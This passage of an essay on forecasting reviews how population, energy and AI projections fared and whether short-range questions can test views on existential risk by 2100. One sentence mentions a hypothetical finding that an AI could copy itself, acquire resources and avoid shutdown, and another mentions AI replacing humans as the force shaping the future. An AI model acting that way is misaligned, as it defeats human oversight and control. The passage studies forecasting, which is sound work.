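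The 1963 forecast shows that a single success can be misleading. Its figure for 1980 was almost exactly right because two errors cancelled by chance. Energy use had grown faster than expected before the embargo and more slowly after it. Anyone who checked the forecast in 1980 would have had good reason to trust its figure for 2000.

### What the successful projections share

Percentage errors make these records hard to compare, because a quantity that barely changes is easy to forecast within a few percent. Comparing each error with the error of a "no change" forecast is fairer. The world had about 2.9 billion people in 1958, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about 3.2 billion in 2000, while the UN's was off by 0.22 billion. The government's energy forecast implies a starting level of about 75 exajoules.

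| Projection | Horizon | Error as a share of the "no change" error |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 1958 | 42 years | 7% |
| World population, 1968 | 32 years | About 17% |
| Global temperature, average of the graded models | Mostly 16 to 40 years | About 30% |
| Global temperature, Hansen's middle scenario | 29 years | About 50% |
| US energy use, government forecast | About 28 years | About 350% |

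The US government would have done more than three times better by assuming that energy use would never grow again.

Craig and colleagues borrow a list of requirements that a model must meet before anyone can have high confidence in its predictions. People must be able to observe the system it describes and collect plenty of accurate data about it. The system's structure must also stay the same over time and when conditions that the model leaves out vary. Satellite orbits meet all of these requirements, but energy demand does not, because its structure changes whenever people change their habits or machines.

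Population and global temperature fall somewhere in between. Both change slowly, because people live a long time and oceans take decades to warm, and forecasters understand the mechanisms behind them. Everyone who will be 40 in 2046 is already 20 today, and carbon dioxide traps heat regardless of government policy. Both projections are unreliable where they depend on choices, such as how many children people have or how much coal they burn.

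Slow change also limits how far a break in a trend can throw off a projection. AIDS was one reason the UN's 20-year projections of life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa were almost five years too high. That was a huge error about how long people would live, but it barely affected the projection of world population.

Technology costs are different because nobody fully understands why solar panels get 10% cheaper each year and nuclear power doesn't. Forecasters can only extend the trend, and the trend can end. The cost of building coal power plants fell for most of the 20th century, then began to rise around 1980. The fastest trends also tend to be the least steady. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell about 25 times as fast as milk prices, but the yearly changes in transistor costs varied about 12 times as much. This fits Albright's finding that forecasters did best on computing,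 where the trend was strong enough to outweigh the noise. The unsteadiness of fast trends also matters for forecasts of AI capabilities, which often extend trends only a few years old.

A forecaster who knows the mechanism behind a trend can also work out when it must stop. In the 1960s, one analyst extended the growing share of US energy that went into making electricity and projected that it would reach 50% by 2000, when it was actually 33%. Because the share could never pass 100%, growth at a constant rate had to end, but he didn't consider when. In the 1970s, by contrast, the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning, and correctly concluded that growth in electricity demand was likely to slow.

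Some forecasts help to cause the change in trend that makes them wrong. If a government reads that demand will double and prevents this with efficiency standards, the forecast will be wrong. Craig and colleagues would still count it as a success because it changed what people did. That is a reasonable way to judge whether a forecast was useful, but it isn't evidence that the forecaster was accurate. Otherwise, forecasters could claim accuracy for almost any failed warning.

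Other breaks come from outside events. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler points out that few energy forecasts anticipated the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Forecasters could not have foreseen those wars from data on past energy use. They can only widen the range to allow for a shock of that size, as Farmer and Lafond's method does based on the surprises that hit other technologies.

### What a projected number leaves out

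In 1958, UN demographers projected the world's population in 2000 to within 4%. A projection can be this accurate over 40 years and still contain almost no information about how people will live. Theirs did not show that many of those people would carry mobile phones or that the Soviet Union would be gone.

The meaning of a quantity may also change over time. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which improved so much that a set from the end of the record isn't really the same product as one from the beginning. A unit of energy stays the same, but people can get more from it. A family in a well-insulated house can be warmer than their grandparents were while using half as much fuel, so we can't tell from a forecast of energy use how comfortable people will be.

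People often need to know something more specific than what forecasters can project well. A farmer needs to know about rain in one valley, not the average temperature of the planet. Someone planning a solar farm needs to know the cost of land, installation and storage as well as the price of panels. A good projection of how many people will be over 80 in 2050 would help a government estimate the demand for care, but not predict whether relatives, paid nurses or robots will provide it.

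## Can short-range questions test long-range views?

Forecasters can't estimate the chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100 by extending a trend line, because humanity has never gone extinct. But people who disagree about 2100 may also disagree about what will happen by 2030. If they do, others can wait a few years, see whose short-range forecasts came true and give more weight to that side's view of 2100. This wouldn't settle the long-range forecast, but it could give people a reason to change their minds within their lifetimes.

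### A worked example

Suppose glaciologists disagree about whether an ice sheet will collapse by 2150. Pessimists think the ice sheet is unstable and put the chance of collapse at 60%. Optimists think it is stable and put the chance at 10%. You find the two camps equally believable, so your estimate is 35%, halfway between theirs.

The camps also disagree about a floating ice shelf that holds the ice sheet back. Pessimists give the shelf a 40% chance of breaking up within five years, and optimists give it 10%. Bayes' rule tells you how much to learn from the result:

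new odds = old odds × (chance the pessimists gave the result / chance the optimists gave it)

If the shelf breaks up, the odds that the pessimists are right rise from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. Your estimate for 2150 then rises to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. If the shelf holds, the odds fall to 60 to 90, or 40%, and your estimate falls to 30%.

A break-up would raise your estimate by 15 points and an intact shelf would lower it by five, but you think an intact shelf is three times as likely, so your expected change is zero. This is always the case, because if you expected the evidence to make you more worried, you should already be more worried.

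If both camps instead give the shelf a 25% chance of breaking up, the odds stay at 1 to 1 and your estimate stays at 35%, whatever the shelf does. You would learn nothing about 2150 from a thousand questions like this, even if both camps answered them very well. This can easily happen when the camps' predictions differ only later, for example if both expect the ice to stay put until the sea has warmed by another degree.

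People sometimes agree on a forecast for different reasons, and a better question can distinguish their views. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. A question about whether the regime would survive would have distinguished their views years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

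The method also requires people to admit what they expected. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls American arguments about the Soviet Union in 1984. Liberals feared that President Reagan would drive it back towards Stalinism, and conservatives thought it would never change. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms surprised both sides. Afterwards conservatives said they had won the Cold War, and liberals said the Soviet economy had been crumbling anyway. Each side would have found it harder to explain the reforms this way if it had written down beforehand what it would conclude from radical reform.

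### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to connect short-range and long-range forecasts began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. From June to October they answered 172 questions, some due within two years and others not until 2100. They explained their reasoning to each other and could earn money by persuading others.

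These were the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and the others from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
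| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Participants who commented on the announcement gave some mundane reasons: other people's notes seemed hastily written, replies could take more than a week, and one participant doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects.

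Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation. People may look for evidence that confirms their opinions, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast won't soon embarrass them. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

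That pattern could also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far surpasses people should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Either way, short-range questions can do little to test the long-range views. The people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators, which is close to the ice shelf example where both camps say 25%.

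The gap between the groups may also partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most committed.

The estimates are also unreliable. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the difference between the two groups' median estimates of extinction risk, which was a factor of about six to eight.

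### Did the accurate forecasters see more risk or less?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat simple forecasts of no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend forecast either.

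On four tests of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%. The superforecasters were closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50.

The institute then compared each person's short-range accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. So far, knowing who forecast well up to 2025 barely helps in deciding whose long-range estimates to believe.

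Someone who cares only about AI might object that the hydrogen questions are irrelevant and that the experts clearly won on AI. On each of the four AI tests, the experts gave the true outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

Those odds don't apply to the risk of extinction. The four results aren't independent, because fast progress in the same kind of AI system caused all of them. More importantly, they are evidence about how quickly AI improves, not about whether it will kill people. A superforecaster who had expected slow progress could correct that forecast and still think extinction very unlikely.

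Scott Alexander picked out three forecasters or groups for their strong results, and one commenter on the tournament noted that all three put the risk from AI above the superforecasters' average. The sample is very small and was chosen by one blogger, and the commenter acknowledged having relatively high estimates too.

### Searching for a question that would change minds

The tournament's organisers had written the questions themselves. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI to find better ones. This was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would change their minds.

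The 11 AI sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The two groups debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that left the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

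At the start, the median sceptic gave the catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Two months later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. At least some of this small change came from outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since both groups could summarize each other's arguments well.

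Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, short-range questions whose answers would change someone's long-range forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect crux with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction due to AI by 2100 | 1% | 40% |
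| Chance of explosive growth by 2030 | 1% | 44% |
| Chance of extinction if the growth happens | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of extinction if it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.7% |

In 2030, Alice and Bob would agree almost completely, whatever happened. At the other extreme, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a participant, alias Eve, who put the risk from AI at 3%. She thought there was a 15% chance of a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people by 2030. Her estimate of the risk would stay at 3% whether or not the attack happened, so she could learn nothing about the risk from the answer.

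The real cruxes were much more like Eve's than Alice and Bob's. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

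This is partly because a sceptic who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they are likely to raise that estimate much. If they saw more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, their current estimate would already have to be above 0.1%. The two groups were also looking for different evidence. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know how AI safety research would go, while sceptics wanted to see actual lethal technologies or AI systems seeking power.

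The groups also disagreed more about the later stages than about the near future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and a question that resolves in 2030 can't do much to settle a disagreement about later centuries.

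A crux can help someone who belongs to neither group even if it doesn't reconcile the two. The median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. Someone who trusts the groups equally should become 96% confident in the concerned group if METR makes the finding, and 43% confident if it doesn't. If each group's final estimate of the risk stayed the same, that person's own estimate would rise from 10% to 19% with the finding, or fall to 9% without it.

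Using short-range questions to test long-range views assumes that the group with the better forecasts for 2030 also has the better view of 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open whether a group's short-range accuracy should increase trust in its long-range views, and by how much.

### Nuclear war by 2097

Tetlock has an older case in which one group did look better at short range. The people who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons in 1997 also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These were the average answers:

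| By | Experts on nuclear weapons | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the experts got the better Brier score over the first two periods, 0.01 against 0.06. They had also forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately. But their success hardly helps with the forecast for 2097, because someone who trusts only the experts would say 40% and someone who trusts only the non-experts would say 42%.

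The experts' lead on nuclear war is also weak evidence of skill. All 34 people were forecasting the same history, and because no nuclear war occurred, the lowest forecasts scored best. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28%. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a war before 2007 would have given the experts the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73.

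The peace of the first 25 years changes how the two groups' forecasts compare. The experts had given an 11% chance of war by 2022 and a 29% chance by 2047, a difference of 18 percentage points. Dividing that by the 89% chance they gave peace until 2022 yields a 20% chance of war between 2022 and 2047. The same calculation for the non-experts yields 15%. It is rough, because it treats each group's average as one person's opinion. But on these figures, anyone who trusts the experts because they worried less about the first 25 years should worry slightly more about the next 25 than someone who trusts the non-experts.

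Forecasters' general theories also seem to have mattered more at longer range. The correlation between believing that nuclear deterrence was fragile and expecting nuclear war rose from 0.55 for the ten-year forecasts to 0.77 for the 100-year ones. A forecaster looking ahead to 2097 has few facts about particular countries to go on and has to rely more on a theory.

### Paying forecasters before the outcome is known

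Short-range questions don't solve the incentive problem, since a forecaster could answer them carefully and still be careless about 2100. Reciprocal scoring is meant to fix this by rewarding people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. For example, two teams might study the same question without contacting each other, and each person's score would depend on how close they came to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and report what it finds, the best way to match it is to do the same. The organisers can pay everyone within weeks, even if the question is about 2100.

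In the tournament, participants predicted what other experts and superforecasters would forecast. People who are good at this also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but nobody knows whether they are accurate on long-range ones. The participants who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

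These results might mean that better forecasters see less danger. But people with ordinary opinions also have an advantage at guessing what most people think, because they can consult their own views. Someone with an unusual opinion can misjudge how many others share it even if the opinion is correct.

A self-resolving market applies a similar idea to traders. In a design by Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen, people forecast one after another, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. Most participants are then paid based on how close they came to the final forecast, while the last few get a flat fee. Because the final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, the final forecast should be the best informed and so a reasonable substitute for the truth.

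The three researchers proved that honesty is an equilibrium in this market, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone expects the others to be honest. The proof assumes idealized traders who draw the right conclusions from each other's forecasts. It doesn't show that real traders would draw those conclusions, or that they know anything about 2100.

Both methods can reward agreement instead of truth. Suppose everyone in two teams privately thinks a disaster has a 5% chance, but expects the other team to say 20% because newspapers keep printing that figure. Anyone who wants the reward will say 20%, so both medians will be 20% and everyone will get a perfect score. The results won't show that nobody believed the number. Forecasters who all make the same honest mistake, such as overlooking a new kind of weapon, would also get perfect scores.

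Organisers can make this harder by mixing in questions that come due soon and not announcing which questions they will score against reality. A forecaster who copies the newspapers would then lose money on some of them. But this protects the long-range answers only if forecasters treat them like the short-range ones, and they could easily guess that a question about 2100 won't be scored against reality any time soon.

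### Does the skill carry over?

All of these tests face the objection that people who forecast the next year well may have no special skill at forecasting the next century. In his conversation at EA Global, Tetlock says the best forecasters in his short-range tournaments were good at recognising patterns, treated their beliefs as hypotheses to test, and could tell a 55% chance from a 45% one. Those abilities might help at any range. But these forecasters also kept adjusting their forecasts as news came in and could see from their scores whether they were improving, feedback that nobody forecasting 2100 gets.

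Some habits that help with short-range forecasts could do harm in long-range ones. Most things stay as they are over a few months, so a forecaster who leans towards "no change" will usually score well. Over decades, small shifts add up, and the same habit could make someone miss the most important changes. Tetlock's team also found that it could win tournaments by pushing its average forecasts towards certainty, for example from 70% to 85% when people with different information agreed. He says this "did occasionally crash and burn". A few such failures have little effect on a score averaged over hundreds of questions, but if humanity wrongly dismissed a risk of extinction and died out, no later forecasts could make up for the mistake.

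Tetlock and colleagues reply that giving good short-range forecasters no extra weight would be just as rash, because it assumes with certainty that their skill disappears over longer ranges. There is a middle position. In the ice sheet example, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that being right about the shelf is evidence of being right about 2150. After a break-up, your confidence in the pessimists should rise to about 65% instead of 80%, and your estimate of the chance of a collapse to about 43% instead of 50%.

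Nobody has good evidence yet about whether that 50% should be 10% or 90%. Some will come in 2030, when the tournament's next large batch of questions comes due and researchers can check whether the people who did best up to 2025 are still ahead. Another batch comes due in 2050.

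## How have long-range forecasts about artificial intelligence fared?

People have made dated forecasts about artificial intelligence since 1950, so some of the long-range ones can already be checked. Most of the famous early forecasts were too optimistic, while many recent ones have been too cautious, especially about mathematics.

### Turing and Simon

The mathematician Alan Turing published one of the earliest long-range forecasts about artificial intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a "70 per cent. chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning". His forecast includes an event, a rough date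 and a threshold, which is more than most forecasts in the collections that Mullins and others graded include.

No machine came close in 2000. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges at an event in London that it was human, partly by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much better test, in which questioners talked to a person and a machine at the same time. The questioners mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona.

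Under the 30% rule that Mullins used, a fifty-year forecast still counts as correct if the event happens up to 15 years late, so Turing's forecast was correct only if the judge accepts the 2014 event. Judged by the 2025 experiment, which is more convincing, his forecast was about 25 years too early.

Turing was nearly right about how much memory computers would have, but he badly underestimated how much the task would need. He expected the computer to need a storage capacity of about 10⁹, or roughly 125 megabytes if he meant binary digits, and an ordinary home computer had about that much memory in 2000. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the models that met his threshold in 2025, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6,500 times as much space at 16 bits each.

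Turing was less optimistic than this forecast suggests. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he guessed that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance of passing his test if no questions were barred.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 computers couldn't hold a conversation or drive through traffic, so the forecast was false. Twenty years is also in the middle of the range where predictions of human-level AI cluster, according to Armstrong and Sotala.

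In 1957 Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction. A grader who ignored dates would count the prediction as fully correct.

### What AI researchers expected

Turing and Simon were two unusually confident people. Surveys show what a whole field expected. In Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 machine-learning researchers gave their forecasts in mid-2016. Among other things, they estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, with at least 24 people answering about each. Several of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened:

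| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Robots could fold clothes in 2025, but more slowly |
| Beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best |
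| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the top human score on the 2024 paper in 2025 |

The researchers' forecasts were about right for poker, too early for laundry and about three years too late for essays. They predicted that the Putnam mathematics competition would take AI 34 years, but it took a little over nine.

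Levermore (2023) scored the survey's short-range forecasts in a post for Rethink Priorities. The Brier score was initially 0.19, but rose to 0.21 after Levermore reconsidered StarCraft and a task about explaining moves in games. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the experts did only slightly better. Levermore thinks the method was a little unfair to them because it often rounded their forecasts down. Levermore also warns that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

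One problem is that researchers may not know what AI can already do outside their own area. A reader who commented on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that respondents to the 2022 survey had predicted several tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them within months. The reader also thought AI had clearly already done at least one other task.

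### When will machines do everything better?

The same surveys also include the question Simon tried to answer. Grace and her colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

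| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the latest survey, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every job are about 70 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. Respondents may have thought about when employers would replace people, although they were told not to. They had also just considered surgeons and truck drivers one at a time, which could have made full automation seem harder.

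The form of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year in which they would give machines a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied 34 years. The published figure of 2047 is a compromise between these two answers, which came from similar groups of people answering logically equivalent questions.

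A single year also doesn't show how unsure the respondents were. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The forecast date for AI that can do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in a single survey after ChatGPT came out. An earlier poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), gave a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 of AI that met an easier standard, doing most professions as well as a typical person.

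Some researchers' forecasts had been moving in the opposite direction, toward later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that included people who had also answered in 2016. In those three years, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which convinced many people that language models would keep improving with size.

### The forecasts about mathematics

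The researchers' largest error so far seems to be about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of that kind within 27 years, or by 2050. In another survey, in December 2024, over 1,000 researchers put the date at about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the problems, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. If the result holds, AI solved the problem less than two years after the second survey, rather than about thirty.

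A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter at most 30% (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

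Scoring forecasts against a distant deadline can hide a large error about how quickly AI would progress. A 60% forecast that AI would solve its first problem by the end of 2040 gets the same respectable-looking Brier score, 0.16, whether the solution comes early or on the last day. Todd, who was on the same panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. That forecast would score 0.86 if the September solution holds, and Todd calls it "woefully off".

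### Cotra's estimate from computing power

The surveys combined the opinions of people who might each have thought about the question for a minute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate an answer in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

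Cotra first estimated from biology how much computation the training would need. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years of life (about 10⁹ seconds) come to 10²⁴ operations. Simulating all the nervous systems in the history of evolution would take about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to figures in between, which she based on using the methods of the time to train a neural network about as capable as a brain. She then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how quickly chips would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. The result was an even chance by about 2050.

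The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the biological figures were irrelevant, because engineers wouldn't use computation the way evolution had. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's range also spanned 17 powers of ten, so her forecast depended heavily on how she weighted the possibilities.

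The part of Cotra's estimate that held up worst was her assumption about algorithms, not brains. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, and their colleagues estimated that the computation needed for language models had been halving about every eight months.

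An error like that can move the forecast date by several years. Suppose transformative AI needs a million times more computation than anyone can afford today, which is about 20 doublings, and that cheaper chips and bigger budgets provide one doubling a year. If better algorithms add another doubling every two and a half years, the total is 1.4 doublings a year and the wait is about 14 years. If they add one every eight months, the total is 2.5 a year and the wait is eight years.

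In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Epoch later built a similar model, the Direct Approach, which replaced the biological figures with measurements of how AI improves with more computation. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's median as 2036 with newer data and Epoch's default inputs, although Epoch's staff didn't treat that as their overall view.

It is too early to tell whether Cotra's forecast is right. But because she wrote out each assumption, other people were able, within four years, to find the one that was wrong. They could not have done this with a researcher's survey answer that gave only a year, such as "2061".

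### Scoring the last two years

In October 2026, Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed forecasts of AI progress made in the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

Todd forecast faster progress than most people did, but AI improved even faster. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% at the end of 2025.

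Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd may have overestimated revenue, with a forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of the year.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and many forecasts, including Todd's, assumed a rate between the new trend and the old one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high one.

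These results are evidence against the superforecasters' judgment on AI, but perhaps weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the misses have the same cause, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The favourable verdict on company leaders depends on a generous margin of error. Todd says you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. If it took 18, the forecast was off by 200% of its horizon, while Mullins's rule allows 30%.

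A stricter count gives a much worse result. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions. Only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most publicized claims, which are probably less accurate than average. The two gradings are compatible if company leaders tend to be right about the direction of change but too early about the date.

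### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has published two detailed scenarios of AI progress. He wrote the first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Jonny Spicer judged more than half of its statements about 2022 to 2024 completely correct. That is impressive because Kokotajlo had offered the scenario as one realistic path, not as a list of forecasts.

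Some of the incorrect forecasts were too cautious. Kokotajlo predicted that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero had already finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. His political forecasts are harder to judge. He expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into rival territories, but nobody has said how divided it would have to be for the forecast to count as correct.

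*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is much bolder. In its scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with the first year of events by calculating how fast each measure had moved relative to it. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, after more data had come in.

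That average covers very different results:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The programming score rose by less than a fifth of the expected amount, while revenue was ahead of schedule. In the scenario, the largest AI company reaches $38 billion in annualised revenue by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion.

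Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they don't seem to have been lenient. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from 65% to at least 75%, and they explain why they think the lower number is a better guide. They also disclose an error in a graph they had shared. The length of programming tasks that AI can do was growing at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of their model.

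If everything moved at 65% of the scenario's speed, the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would become about 49, and superintelligence would arrive around May 2029. At 75% it would arrive in late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust this calculation because they expect growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow, which makes their date up to a year later. A more basic limitation is that the first year tests only the early part of the scenario, in which companies release better products, and not the later part, in which AI speeds up its own development.

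### Current timelines

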